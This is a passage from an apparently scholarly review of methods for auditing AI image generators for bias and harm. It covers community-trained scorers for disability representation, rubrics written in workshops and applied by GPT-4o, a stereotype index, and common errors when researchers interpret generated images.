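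*Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) analyses comments by students in Ghana and two regions of India who had chosen "Other" from a list of harms. One student had asked for Indian children greeting their elders with respect and expected a child touching an elder's feet, but the image showed a handshake. Others objected to a man waving with his left hand, which people in part of Ghana frown on, and to a monitor lizard in a house, which is a bad omen in Karnataka. The students had attended workshops on AI harms, which may have made them more inclined to object, so a count of their objections is unreliable. But a single well-explained objection can still reveal a harm missing from a list made up of violence, sex, hatred and stereotypes.

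The comments are much weaker evidence of how common such objections are. Students in Nigeria also took part, but added text to only 0.3% of their submissions, compared with 15% to 22% elsewhere. They probably filled in the form differently, since the standard list is unlikely to have suited Nigeria perfectly. An AI model also did the first grouping of the comments, and Rastogi and colleagues warn that it may have missed non-Western themes entirely.

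### Telling a gap from noise

If a list lacks a category, several people should independently give the same reason for the same picture. Suppose 5% of all comments mention distorted bodies, and each picture has five comments by different people. If the remarks were scattered at random, the chance that at least three of the five mention distortion would be

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

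That is about one picture in a collection of 1,000. If 20 pictures reached this level, the comments would reflect something in the pictures, but this would not yet show that distortion is a harm or that it affected anyone's score.

An auditor could test whether the feature people mention affected their scores by changing only that feature. New annotators would see either the distorted face or a repaired version. If the distortion affected the scores, the repaired face should get a lower harm score. For the sleeping man, the auditor could turn the red paint blue. If the scores stayed the same, the comments about blood would look more like rationalisation.

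The new category also needs testing on pictures that were not used to devise it. One group of annotators would use the old list, and another would use the list with "disturbing distortion" added. Since annotators will sometimes tick any extra option, a third group should get the old list plus a decoy, such as "unpleasant colours". If the old list had a real gap, annotators would agree more about the new category than about the decoy, and would tick "other" less often.

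Studies should randomly assign annotators to receive either training with examples of bias or no training, and to write their reasons either before or after seeing the list. Each annotator should explain a random sample of their ratings, including the "not harmful" ones, so that the results don't depend on who likes to write. Repeating a few images weeks later would show how much each person's own answers vary.

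The choice of annotators can still make a cultural difference look like noise. If only one of 30 annotators comes from Ghana, and no one else objects to a left-handed wave, that annotator's objection looks like an error. An auditor would need to ask several more Ghanaians, separately, before dismissing it.

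## Turning a community's judgement into an automatic score

A developer comparing versions of an image generator may have thousands of pictures to assess, far more than people can discuss in workshops. Model judges can score them cheaply, but they lack information about what a particular community considers a good picture. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes a model, called a Community Scorer, trained to predict how one disability organisation would rate a new picture. The researchers made a separate scorer for each of three organisations, which represent people with vision impairments in Kenya, people of short stature in Kenya and people with dwarfism in the United States.

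### Four hundred photographs

The organisations first had to decide how they wanted pictures to show them. *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. A community lead at each organisation worked on the project three days a week for three months. The leads began by choosing about ten photographs that represented their community well and explaining each choice. They then laid out a magazine cover and feature pages, which made them think about how outsiders would see the pictures, and discussed the themes with other members. The American lead re-cropped a photograph of entertainers with dwarfism to include the audience, who were members of the community. Without the audience, viewers might have thought the performers were being exploited.

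Each organisation then collected a Community Library of 400 photographs and sorted them into themes such as education, work and family. For each photograph, the lead wrote down why it was a good representation, and GPT-4o turned the photograph and this explanation into a prompt. The organisations decide who may use their libraries. *Terms of Care* (2026) describes how three disability communities wrote their own licences for such datasets.

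In the four levels of measurement, the library of photographs replaces a written definition. Photographs can capture knowledge that people find hard to put into words, such as what gives a picture the wrong "vibe". But a library is harder to dispute than a written definition, because critics can't tell which features of a photograph the community cared about without reading the lead's explanation.

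### Three hundred ratings

The researchers gave 100 prompts from each library to three generators, Imagen 4 Ultra, GPT Image 1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, which made about 300 pictures per community. They chose generators of differing quality so that the scorer would learn from both good and bad pictures. The lead rated each picture from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good) for how well it represented the community.

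They asked for a single overall rating because the leads had struggled with finer distinctions in early trials. The leads could not say consistently whether making a disabled person look like a child was worse than leaving out the disability, and they could not judge representation separately from image quality when the quality was poor. An overall rating also let the leads decide what mattered most. For example, the lead for Kenyans with vision impairments would give a high rating to a picture of a blind learner among sighted classmates, with both hands correctly placed on a braille device, even if the device had slight errors that would fail a checklist of accurate equipment.

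The researchers then fine-tuned Phi-4-Multimodal, a fairly small Microsoft model that accepts pictures and text. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small set of examples. They used 70% of each lead's ratings for training and the rest to choose the best version of the scorer. The scorer receives a picture, its prompt and a short description of the community, and returns a number from 1 to 5. The 400 photographs influence it only through the prompts and the description. Training took under four hours per community on one graphics processor. Performance levelled off at about 300 ratings, and the scorer was unreliable for one community that had provided fewer.

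### How closely the scores match the ratings

For the test, the researchers wrote 40 new prompts per community, such as "A blind cowboy riding on the plain." The same leads rated between 90 and 120 of the resulting pictures per community. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which checks whether two sets of scores put pairs of pictures in the same order:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

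Suppose a lead rates four pictures 5, 4, 2 and 1, and the scorer gives them 4, 5, 3 and 1. Of the six possible pairs, the scorer reverses one, the first two pictures, and orders the other five as the lead does, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. A tau of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means they have no relationship.

| Measure | Vision impairment, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Dwarfism, US |
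|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore (match with the prompt) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| HPSv2 (what people in general prefer) | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| VQ² (match with the prompt, tested with questions) | 0.00 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| CAIRE (cultural relevance) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LLaVAScore (match with the prompt, rated by an AI model) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Phi-4 without fine-tuning | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
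| Community Scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

If we ignore ties, a scorer with a tau of 0.50 orders 75% of pairs as the lead does, and one with a tau of 0.22 orders 61% the same way. Guessing would give 50%, and CLIPScore gets between 51% and 57%. CLIPScore measures how well a picture fits its prompt, but a picture can fit the prompt "a teacher of short stature" and still make the teacher look like a child. The judgements of these three communities give auditors almost no support for reporting CLIPScore as a sign of good representation.

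The Community Scorers' improvement over the same model without fine-tuning is statistically significant for every community. Their lead over LLaVAScore, the best existing metric overall, is less certain. It is 0.07, 0.15 and 0.16 for the three communities, with p-values of 0.19, 0.08 and 0.03. Correcting for three tests lowers the usual threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, and none of the p-values is below that. For Kenyans with vision impairments, CAIRE did slightly better than LLaVAScore, so the lead over the best existing metric there is only 0.05.

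All three gaps favour the Community Scorers. Fisher's method, which combines the p-values of independent tests, gives a combined p-value of about 0.02. That is fair evidence that the ratings add something, though the two dwarfism tests used the same prompts and so weren't fully independent.

### What the scorers may have learned

A scorer could agree with a lead without learning much about the community. Before fine-tuning, Phi-4 gave nearly every picture a 4 or 5, so its scores barely distinguished them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to use the whole scale. The training and test pictures also came from the same three generators, chosen because their quality differed. A scorer could have achieved a positive tau just by recognising the weakest generator's style and marking it down. Calculating tau separately for each generator's pictures would show how much of the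 agreement remains.

Another useful test would be to swap the two dwarfism organisations' scorers. If the American scorer predicted the Kenyan lead's ratings as well as the Kenyan one did, both would probably be measuring something general, such as realistic body proportions. If it did worse, that would support the researchers' view that each community needs its own scorer. The organisations do differ in what they want to show, as the American library emphasises family and celebration, while the Kenyan lead stressed education and professional achievement.

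The researchers deliberately chose test prompts that overlap with the libraries' themes, because they wanted to know whether the scorers could judge subjects the communities cared about. Both the library for Kenyans with vision impairments and its test prompts include classrooms, workplaces and parents with children. The results therefore give little evidence of how the scorers would handle unfamiliar subjects. The prompts' wording was less tailored to the communities than their subjects were. The Kenyan lead had chosen the term "people of short stature", but most of that organisation's test prompts use "dwarfism".

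The method is also limited by having only one rater per community, its lead. The researchers argue that long consultation gave each lead the authority to speak for the members. The lead for Kenyans with vision impairments, for example, had consulted more than 50 people. But consulting members about photographs doesn't establish that they would rate generated pictures as the lead did, and the scorer can learn only from the lead's ratings.

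That lead's own ratings were not stable either. When the lead rated some of the pictures again six months later, the two rounds agreed at 0.54 on quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The scorer agreed with the lead's test ratings at only 0.24. The lead lowered several ratings in the second round after noticing a blindfold or an implausible guide dog, so the lead had initially missed some faults that a scorer ought to detect.

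### Filtering pictures

The researchers also tested the scorers as filters that let through only pictures with a score of 4 or more. Phi-4 without fine-tuning let through 95% to 100% of the pictures the leads had rated bad (1 or 2). The Community Scorers let through 20% to 50% of the bad pictures and 69% to 90% of the good ones (4 or 5).

Suppose a generator makes 50 good and 50 bad pictures. With the worst of these rates, the filter would pass about 35 good pictures and 25 bad ones, so 42% of what users see would be bad, compared with 50% without the filter. With the best rates, it would pass 45 good pictures and 10 bad ones, so 18% would be bad.

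The filter's task was easier than it would be in a product, because people had screened the pictures first. To protect the leads, disability experts removed sexual or violent pictures, malformed bodies, pictures that left out the disability, and demeaning additions such as elf ears on a person with dwarfism. If ten attempts at a prompt produced nothing acceptable, they used one that wasn't sexual or violent. The pictures given to the scorers therefore included some of the other faults, but too few to make the scorers reliable at detecting such pictures. The researchers say they have not validated the scorers for extreme harms, so a company would need a separate filter for the worst pictures.

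The scorers also rejected 10% to 31% of the good pictures. Users would lose little if these were a random selection, but if they were mostly pictures of farmers, or of people with rarer types of dwarfism, the filter would leave out part of the community it was meant to serve. To check, a developer would have to compare rejection rates by theme, as auditors of safety filters have to compare refusals by identity.

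### Rubrics written with communities

Johnson and colleagues kept the criteria in words. Their workshops involved ten blind or low-vision people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Participants looked at generated pictures and photographs of six objects, said which images a company could show to the public, and explained why. The researchers turned these explanations into rubrics of yes-or-no criteria. A guide cane, for example, must be a long stick with white sections and a tip at the bottom, and must not have a curved handle or look like a wooden walking stick or a candy cane. A picture counts as appropriate only if it meets every criterion.

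Most of the criteria concern whether the object would work and whether people would recognise it. Participants objected to canes that looked like walking sticks because those are mainly for sighted people. Some of this knowledge was missing from the rubrics GPT-4o wrote on its own. One required a braille notetaker to "include a display for visual feedback", which is no use to a blind person. GPT-4o's rubric for the Kasavu saree, however, was close to the one from the workshops.

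To check the rubrics, a researcher applied them to the workshop pictures, and the results matched the participants' majority view for more than 80% of the pictures. The same judgements had shaped the rubrics, which weakens this evidence. The researchers then generated 50 new pictures of each object with five generators and compared GPT-4o's use of the rubrics with their own. The last column of the table gives the agreement a judge would reach by calling every picture inappropriate.

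| Object | Appropriate, by researchers | Appropriate, by GPT-4o | Agreement | Agreement if always "inappropriate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (snake boat) | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

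The guide cane is the only object for which GPT-4o clearly beats a judge that rejects everything. For the other objects, high agreement means as little as it did for Mack and colleagues' model judge. A developer relying on GPT-4o would believe that about one snake boat in six was acceptable, when none was.

The criteria show where the automatic judge fails, which a single score can't do. GPT-4o agreed with the researchers on 98% of pictures about whether a cane was white, but on only 39% about whether the braille was valid. It did worst on shapes, arrangements and materials, many of which participants considered highly important. Developers can also use the criteria to see what to fix. GPT Image 1 mostly failed on the drum because it added decorative patterns to the body, while the pictures from DALL-E 3, Flux and Stable Diffusion lacked the black circular membrane that gives the drum its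 tone.

Some of what participants said was lost when the researchers turned it into criteria. Blind participants consistently preferred notetakers with braille keyboards, partly because showing them supports their case for public investment in accessible technology, but the rubric also accepts an ordinary keyboard. Participants from Kerala agreed that a picture of a snake boat should include the oarsman who stands and steers the team, but a boat with no oarsmen automatically meets six of the rubric's ten criteria, including the one about the standing oarsman.

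### An index of stereotypes

Researchers can also write a rubric themselves, from theory and previous studies. Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, did this for their Social Stereotype Index. They examined 15 sets of generated pictures, had GPT-4o suggest stereotypes in them, and used earlier research to organise the results into questions. For pictures of nationalities, 12 questions ask whether the pictures reinforce a negative stereotype about things such as clothing, food or skin tone. There are nine questions for occupations and ten for adjectives such as "beautiful". GPT-4o answers each with 1 for yes or 0 for no, and

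index = number of stereotypes found / number of questions

If it finds stereotypes about clothing, food and lifestyle in pictures of "a Bangladeshi person", the index is 3/12 = 0.25.

Barve and colleagues applied this to 1,200 pictures, four from each of DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stability AI Core for each of 100 prompts. They report that GPT-4o's answers matched experts' answers 88% of the time. The experts were two members of the research team, who checked 90 sets of pictures using GPT-4o's explanations, which may have swayed them. Since GPT-4o answered "no" to about three quarters of the questions on average, a judge that always answered "no" might have matched the experts about 75% of the time.

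The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the prompts to reduce stereotyping. For example, the prompt "A Bangladeshi person" was changed to describe a confident, smartly dressed person in a modern city. The index fell from 0.36 to 0.14 for nationalities, from 0.35 to 0.11 for occupations and from 0.37 to 0.18 for adjectives. GPT-4o had also helped to draft the questions and had scored the results, so the fall partly shows that the new pictures met GPT-4o's own standard for avoiding stereotypes.

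Equal weighting also makes the index easy to lower without changing who appears, because new backgrounds, clothes and props can outweigh an unchanged gender. After the rewriting, the pictures of dietitians still showed only women, and those of musicians still showed a Black man with a guitar, now at a public concert. For "a felon", the index fell from 0.77 to 0.33, but the new pictures no longer seemed to show a felon. None of the index's questions cover whether a picture still fits the prompt.

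Barve and colleagues interviewed 17 people in the United States, who compared original and refined pictures without knowing that AI had made them. They preferred the refined picture in 72 of 153 comparisons and the original in 66, and were undecided in 15. Refinement had cut the index by more than half but made almost no difference to which pictures people liked.

This doesn't prove the index wrong, because people may like stereotypes. One participant expected a Bangladeshi man to have dark skin and a beard, but based this on Indian friends. Another said the original pictures of "a beautiful person" matched his expectations, then preferred the refined set when he saw how varied it was. The interviews show that the refined pictures sometimes lost details people found meaningful. We can't tell from them whether Bangladeshis would feel better represented by an office worker in a city than by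 a trader in a market, because the researchers chose participants for general diversity, not for belonging to the groups portrayed.

### Reasons, disagreements and unrated harms

A number can preserve a community's rough order of preference and make thousands of pictures comparable, but the reasons behind it are harder to keep. One generated picture showed a woman of short stature teaching at a blackboard. The Kenyan lead approved of the scene but rated the picture "bad", a score of 2, because the woman looked like a child in uniform and her stool lacked the extra step that would stop her from falling. Thieme and colleagues had made comments optional to save the leads work. A developer who saw only the score wouldn't know whether to change the woman or the stool, and a scorer trained on it would have to infer the reasons from other examples.

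Disagreement also disappears, though at different stages of the process. In Nairobi, 16 people with vision impairments discussed what the library should show, and some feared that rural scenes would reinforce stereotypes. No rural members were present. The lead later visited the rural members, met blind farmers and added farming as a sub-theme, with 13 photographs. The library records this compromise, but the scorer's output can't show that members disagreed or how many still object.

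Johnson and colleagues removed disputed features from the rubric before scoring. Participants disagreed about whether a cane with red reflective tape was acceptable, so the rubric doesn't mention tape. Across the workshops, they disagreed on a third of the pictures. The researchers warn that keeping only what people agree on may reproduce the dominant view within a community. A developer could preserve more of the disagreement by reporting the score with and without the disputed criterion.

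Some wishes apply to a set of pictures as a whole, so scoring each picture separately can't capture them. The American lead was open to pictures of a future in which people with dwarfism are fully accepted, but also wanted some that showed strangers staring, because that still happens. A scorer can rate staring high or low in each picture, but it can't check whether some of the pictures in a set show it. Likewise, a generator that produced the same excellent picture of a classroom a thousand times would score highly each time. The Community Scorer researchers accept that diversity needs its own measure.

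The hardest omission to detect in a score is a harm that nobody thought to rate. The guide-cane rubric covers only the cane, so a picture of a blindfolded man holding a correctly drawn cane would pass. An index of zero from Barve and colleagues means that GPT-4o found none of the listed stereotypes, and they acknowledge that a fixed list may miss subtler ones. The Community Libraries start from what members want to see, which spares them from studying insulting pictures but gives them fewer chances to name new insults. Developers who use any of these scores would therefore need people to keep inspecting a random sample of the pictures that pass. Those people would need to include members who did not help write the rules, and all of them would need to be able to object in their own words.

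## Researchers reading the images themselves, and how interpretation goes wrong

Rubrics and scorers can capture only what somebody has already noticed in the pictures. In many studies that person is a researcher, who interprets a collection of pictures without asking annotators or the people portrayed. Such studies are cheap, and a trained reader can see things that most annotators would miss. But these researchers have nobody to correct them, and their interpretations go wrong in several well-known ways.

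### From smiles to personas

*The Digital Mirror*, which found that generators showed older men but young women, took this approach. Its researchers chose 85 occupations from Finnish employment statistics, ranging from under 10% women to over 90%. In March and April 2024 they had DALL-E 3 and Ideogram make four pictures for each, 680 in all. They discarded 78 for reasons such as a helmet hiding the face, leaving 602. Another 167 pictures showed students and professors in eleven fields.

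Their analysis followed the six phases that the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke set out for thematic analysis:

1. They studied every picture and noted possible patterns.
2. They coded each picture for gender, expression, direction of gaze, signs of ageing, and clothing and accessories.
3. They grouped the codes into possible themes.
4. They checked these against the whole collection and dropped some, including gaze, because women and men did not differ.
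5. They defined and named the remaining themes.
6. They wrote up the results.

The researchers ended with two themes: a "warm female persona", which combines youthfulness with kindness expressed through smiling, and an "analytical male persona", which combines "greying with pride" with a "contemplative demeanour".

The evidence about smiling is strong. Across both generators, 72.9% of the women smiled, compared with 29.5% of the men. Some of this gap could arise because women appeared more often in jobs such as care work, where everybody smiles more. The researchers reported smiles separately for jobs in which most Finnish workers are women, and for Ideogram we can use their figures to calculate how often people smiled in the other jobs.

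| Ideogram's pictures | Women smiling | Men smiling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs held mostly by women | 82.4% | 50.0% | 32 points |
| All other jobs | 58.8% | 29.5% | 29 points |
| All jobs | 74.5% | 33.3% | 41 points |

The choice of jobs therefore explains about a quarter of the gap, and the women in Ideogram's images smiled more than the men in both kinds of job.

There is less evidence from DALL-E 3, which drew only 39 women and 272 men. Just three of those women had jobs in which women make up less than 60% of the workforce, so the study provides almost no evidence about how DALL-E 3 portrays women in such jobs.

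The researchers' conclusion that image generators tend to draw students as women and professors as men goes against the data. Ideogram drew 70% of its professors as men, but its 38 students were split almost evenly, with 55% women. DALL-E 3 drew 42 of its 43 students as men.

The theme names also obscure how often the images show men smiling. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a methods guide, defines a theme as a pattern of shared meaning organised around a central concept. Warmth could be such a concept, but the researchers sorted their themes by gender, which left no place for a warm man. Their collection contains 140 smiling women and 121 smiling men, and among DALL-E 3's pictures, smiling men outnumber smiling women by 75 to 26.

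### Reading a generated picture as art

Art historians have developed more detailed ways of describing pictures. *A Framework for Critical Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Foka, 2024) applies two of them to image generators. Formal analysis examines a picture's composition, light, colour and use of space. Iconographic analysis identifies objects and gestures with conventional meanings, such as a halo.

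Foka gave DALL-E two descriptions of a construction site manager that differed only in the pronoun, "she" or "he". The woman crouched with an intense stare, like a character in an action film, while the man stood upright and relaxed in a suit. Counting one woman and one man would suggest gender balance, but a researcher doing a formal reading also looks at posture and dress, which affect who seems to be in charge.

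Researchers who interpret an image's symbols can wrongly fault a generator for omitting details that the prompt didn't specify. Foka described Jan van Eyck's *Arnolfini Portrait* (1434) to three generators without naming it, then criticised DALL-E for leaving out the single lit candle, the figurine of Saint Margaret and the convex mirror. The prompt did include a mirror that reflects hidden figures, but it mentioned neither the candle nor the saint, only symbolic objects with "religious implications".

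Foka's *Playing Bias* (2026) turns the approach into a classroom game that separates observation from interpretation. Teams earn one point for an observation, such as "the figure's hands are empty", and two for linking a detail to a meaning, such as an upward gaze to spiritual authority. They earn another two for a testable claim about the generator, such as that it associates power with men. In a later round, they write pairs of prompts that differ in a single cue. Where the software allows it, Foka advises using the same seed within a set of variations and changing it between sets.

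Fifteen fine-arts students in Greece tried the game and wrote 22 team memos, each linking at least two observations to interpretations. The study had no comparison group, and only one person coded the memos, so Foka presents the findings as illustrative. The better argument for the game is that a reader who rejects a team's interpretation can still check the observation it was based on.

### Patterns that arise by chance

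Someone who looks closely at a few pictures will notice dozens of features, and some will recur by chance. Suppose a generator puts each of 20 unrelated features, such as glasses, a window or a raised hand, in half of its pictures, and a researcher looks at four of them.

chance that a given feature appears in all four = 0.5⁴ = 1/16

chance that none of the 20 does = (15/16)²⁰ ≈ 0.28

chance that at least one does = 1 − 0.28 = 72%

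The researcher will therefore usually find a feature that "always" appears. If a feature missing from all four pictures also counts as a pattern, the chance of finding a pattern rises to 93%.

Large studies can have the same weakness at the level of detail. *Visual Orientalism in the AI Era* (2025) draws on 396 pictures covering 12 countries, 11 concepts and 3 generators, which works out to one picture per combination. The 33 pictures of each country may support a general comparison, but any remark about how one generator depicts one concept in one country rests on a single picture. Four AI models helped to code the pictures, but even if all four agreed about what a picture showed, their agreement would not be evidence that the picture was typical.

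The remedy is to test each idea on new pictures, as with new categories of harm. If the generator draws a feature half the time, the chance that all of the next eight pictures include it is only 0.4%.

New pictures add evidence only if they differ from the earlier ones. *Pixels of Prejudice* (Elhosary, 2025) analysed 1,200 news-style pictures that DALL-E 3 made from 300 prompts on subjects such as poverty and migration. The four pictures for each prompt were nearly identical. The reported counts of gender, age and ethnicity are all multiples of four, which suggests that every picture in a set received the same codes. The significance tests nevertheless treat the pictures as independent. When the prompt left gender open, 624 pictures showed men and 212 showed women. Counting each set once reduces these figures to 156 and 53. Men still clearly dominate, but a smaller difference might not have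 remained statistically significant.

### Which pictures reach the reader

Only 35 of Elhosary's 300 prompts were neutral, and another 35 deliberately asked for a particular slant. Elhosary wrote the other 230 in response to pictures that looked biased. The prompt "poor person" produced pictures of four distressed Black men, so the next prompts were "poor Western person" and "poor resilient Western person". Later, "poor Western happy woman" produced exaggerated smiles.

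This is a good way to learn how a generator responds to correction. But it makes the overall percentages hard to interpret, because another researcher would have objected to different pictures and written different prompts. The 140 pictures from the neutral prompts would give a fairer account of DALL-E 3's defaults if Elhosary reported them separately.

Researchers also choose which images to print. To show that DALL-E 3 treats refugees unequally, Elhosary prints an image of a dishevelled Syrian man holding his child in a dusty place beside one of a Ukrainian mother in a clean, orderly scene. Readers can't tell how many other pairs showed such a striking contrast. Researchers can choose illustrations at random, print whole sets, or place the clearest counterexample next to the clearest example. They can also give every item repeated attention and avoid building themes from a few vivid ones,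 a rule of Braun and Clarke's that *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students, adopts.

### Meanings the reader brings

*The Digital Mirror* coded expressions as "toothy smile", "smile", "neutral", "focused" or "serious", and concluded that the women looked friendly and submissive and the men logical and analytical. The paper cites research that links broad smiles to perceived warmth, so "friendly" is reasonable, but "submissive" needs more support. Nobody outside the research team judged the pictures, and other viewers might see a smiling surgeon as confident or a man with a neutral expression as bored.

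Theory can make this problem worse by explaining opposite results equally well. Foka took the crouching, energetic site manager as a sign that DALL-E portrays women as less authoritative than men. In the classroom study, students reached a similar conclusion about female carpenters because the women posed decoratively while the men looked well equipped. Both readings may be right, but if active and passive poses both count as evidence that women lack authority, it is hard to say what picture would count against the idea.

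As a partial safeguard, teams in Foka's game decide which oppositions to look for, such as authority and passivity, before generating any images. They could also write down which poses count as each. A stronger test would hide the two site managers' faces and hair and ask people who don't know the purpose of the study which one is in charge. If they chose the crouching figure as often as the standing one, that would count against the reading.

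The game's training may also change what people report, as WeAudit's worked examples may have done. Students received a glossary that linked theoretical terms to visual cues, such as the "male gaze" to camera angle. The glossary helped them explain what they saw, but it may also lead them to see a male gaze in any image with a tilted camera angle. The scoring also rewards a clear hypothesis about bias, so a team that sees no difference has a reason to keep looking.

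### From an output to its cause

Researchers often infer from skewed images that the training data is flawed. Elhosary attributes the uniform sets to biases in DALL-E 3's training data, and the Western-looking people to too many Western pictures in it. Foka suspects the same cause for the orientalist details that two generators added to modernised versions of the Arnolfini portrait. These explanations are plausible, but the outputs can't establish them. Captions, filters and later adjustments also shape what a generator draws. As Foka notes, OpenAI's system alters users' prompts before DALL-E 3 receives them, so the skew could enter at that stage.

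To support a causal claim, researchers need evidence about how the system was made. Jordan Taylor, who led the workshops with queer artists, has since studied the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a tool that scores how attractive pictures are. The non-profit LAION used it to select pictures for a dataset on which Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) audits the predictor's scores and then traces its origins.

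The audit had three parts. In LAION's dataset, the researchers compared the captions of pictures that scored at least 6.5 out of 10 with the captions of all 1.2 billion pictures. Captions that mentioned women were more common among the high scorers than chance would predict, and captions that mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less common. The researchers then ran the predictor on 81,444 works from the online encyclopedia WikiArt. It gave 6.5 or more to 208 of the 214 pictures by Edouard Cortès, who painted realistic city scenes, to one of 762 by Picasso, and to none of the 4,968 abstract paintings. Finally, they scored 249,351 pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, including those in these departments:

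| Museum department | Pictures | Median score | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 35 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 60 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0 |

The researchers also looked at 97 pictures, drawn at random from each range of scores so that they couldn't choose only convenient examples. The high-scoring pictures all showed landscapes, cityscapes or people.

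To explain these preferences, they used trace ethnography, which reconstructs what people did from the documents they left behind. They read LAION's announcement, its code and the descriptions of its training data. In an old chat message, they also found an unlisted video in which LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, explains how he built the predictor. He chose its design "just from visual inspection" and weighted its three sources of training data according to his own taste.

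About 60% of the training pictures came from an English-language photography contest website and had a median of 201 ratings each. Another 34% were AI-generated pictures that enthusiasts had rated, and the 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4% of those ratings. The remaining 6% were logos that 18 volunteers had rated. In both smaller sources, the median picture had only one rating.

The audit found that the predictor favours realistic pictures, and the documents give good reason to think this is because it was trained mostly on photographs, with scores from photographers. Retraining the predictor without the contest photographs would test this further. If abstract paintings then scored higher, that would show the photographs were a cause.

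Taylor and colleagues also argue that the predictor has an "imperial gaze", because it gave no top scores to African, Islamic or Native American art. But it may simply score flat pictures higher than photographs of objects, as they partly acknowledge. In the table, Greek and Roman art and European sculpture also scored low. A fairer comparison would use only paintings, such as Persian and European portraits. Japanese woodblock prints did well, with 60 of the museum's 177 top scores. Taylor and colleagues relate this to a long Western fascination with "eastern" art, but then both high and low scores for non-Western art would count as evidence for the same theory.

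Their third claim, of a "male gaze", rests on the captions that mention women and on Schuhmann's personal role. Yet nude paintings, a genre central to most discussions of the male gaze, scored among the lowest in WikiArt. Portrait photographs on the contest website might explain the captions just as well as Schuhmann's taste does.

The researchers could not learn from the documents why Schuhmann chose those three sources, and they say finding out would take interviews. The documents also don't show how much the predictor changed Stable Diffusion's pictures. Measuring that would require training one generator on the selected pictures and another on an unselected sample of the same size. Outsiders have far fewer documents for a closed system such as DALL-E 3, so claims about its training data usually remain hypotheses.

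### Recognising a group by its stereotype

Elhosary's coders sorted people into "Western", "Asian", "Black/African" and "Arab". Coders can judge people in generated pictures only by their skin, features and clothes. Elhosary also reports that DALL-E 3 often showed Arabs in keffiyehs, a type of traditional headscarf. If coders use the headscarf to decide who is Arab, this finding is partly circular.

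Suppose a generator makes 40 pictures of "an Arab man", half of them in keffiyehs. A coder who can't see the prompt labels all 20 men in keffiyehs as Arab, but only five of the others, recording a man in a business suit, for example, as "Western". The coder will report that 80% of Arab men wore keffiyehs, when the true figure is 50%, because the count leaves out men who would have weakened the stereotype.

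Elhosary's coders agreed closely when they relabelled 120 pictures, with a chance-corrected score (Scott's pi) between 0.89 and 1.00, but this agreement would not expose a stereotype they shared. A better method is to define the group by the prompt and count keffiyehs in every picture made from it. When the prompt names no group, the researcher can report the keffiyeh without assigning the man an ethnicity.

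### Whether to print the picture

A paper about demeaning pictures can spread them. Taylor and colleagues recall a related case from image research, in which male researchers digitised a photograph of the *Playboy* model Lena Forsén in 1973 to test compression software. It became a standard test picture, and the engineering publisher IEEE banned it from its journals only in 2024, after decades of criticism that it demeaned women.

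Most generated pictures show no specific real person, so consent is seldom an issue. But members of the group portrayed still have to see them, and anyone can copy a figure out of a paper and share it without the paper's criticism. Leaving out every picture is also a problem, because readers then have to trust the researcher's description.

An auditor can often avoid the choice by describing the picture in words, printing only the detail that matters, and giving the full set to other researchers on request. If a picture is necessary, a critical note inside the image will appear in any copy. People from the group portrayed can advise on which pictures are worth printing. The researchers and students who generate the material also need protection. Foka recommends that teachers run sensitive prompts about identity themselves, so that students don't come across harmful results unprepared.

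### The dispute over agreement

A second person reading the pictures would reveal many of these errors, but some qualitative researchers refuse to measure agreement between readers. Karhu, Smolander and Kasurinen (2026), in *To Vibe Research or Not to Vibe Research?*, trace this refusal to a division between two traditions. "Small-q" research treats the researcher's influence as a source of error to reduce, while "Big-Q" research treats the researcher's perspective as a resource.

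*Conceptual and design thinking for thematic analysis* distinguishes three schools of the method: one built on coding reliability, one that uses a codebook more flexibly, and reflexive thematic analysis, which Braun and Clarke developed. Elhosary's quantitative coding belongs with the first. Such a study needs a measure of agreement between coders, because if one coder calls a face neutral and another calls it negative, the reported share of negative pictures depends on who did the coding.

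*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* states that agreement isn't a goal in reflexive analysis, because a second analyst would produce a different account that isn't necessarily better or worse. In *Quality in thematic analysis*, Braun and Clarke quote a reviewer who told them to explain how they had "attempted to avoid bias", which they regard as a misunderstanding of their method. A University of Auckland checklist for reviewers lists agreement statistics in a reflexive study as a possible sign of confusion.

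Reflexive researchers check their work in other ways, by stating their own standpoint, attending to every item, and showing enough material for readers to judge each theme. In *A critical review of the reporting of reflexive thematic analysis*, Braun and Clarke (2024) assessed 31 health papers by whether the parts of each study fitted together. For *Label from Somewhere* (2026), two researchers each coded all the material, then met to compare their readings and discuss how their backgrounds had shaped those readings. The paper reports no agreement figure.

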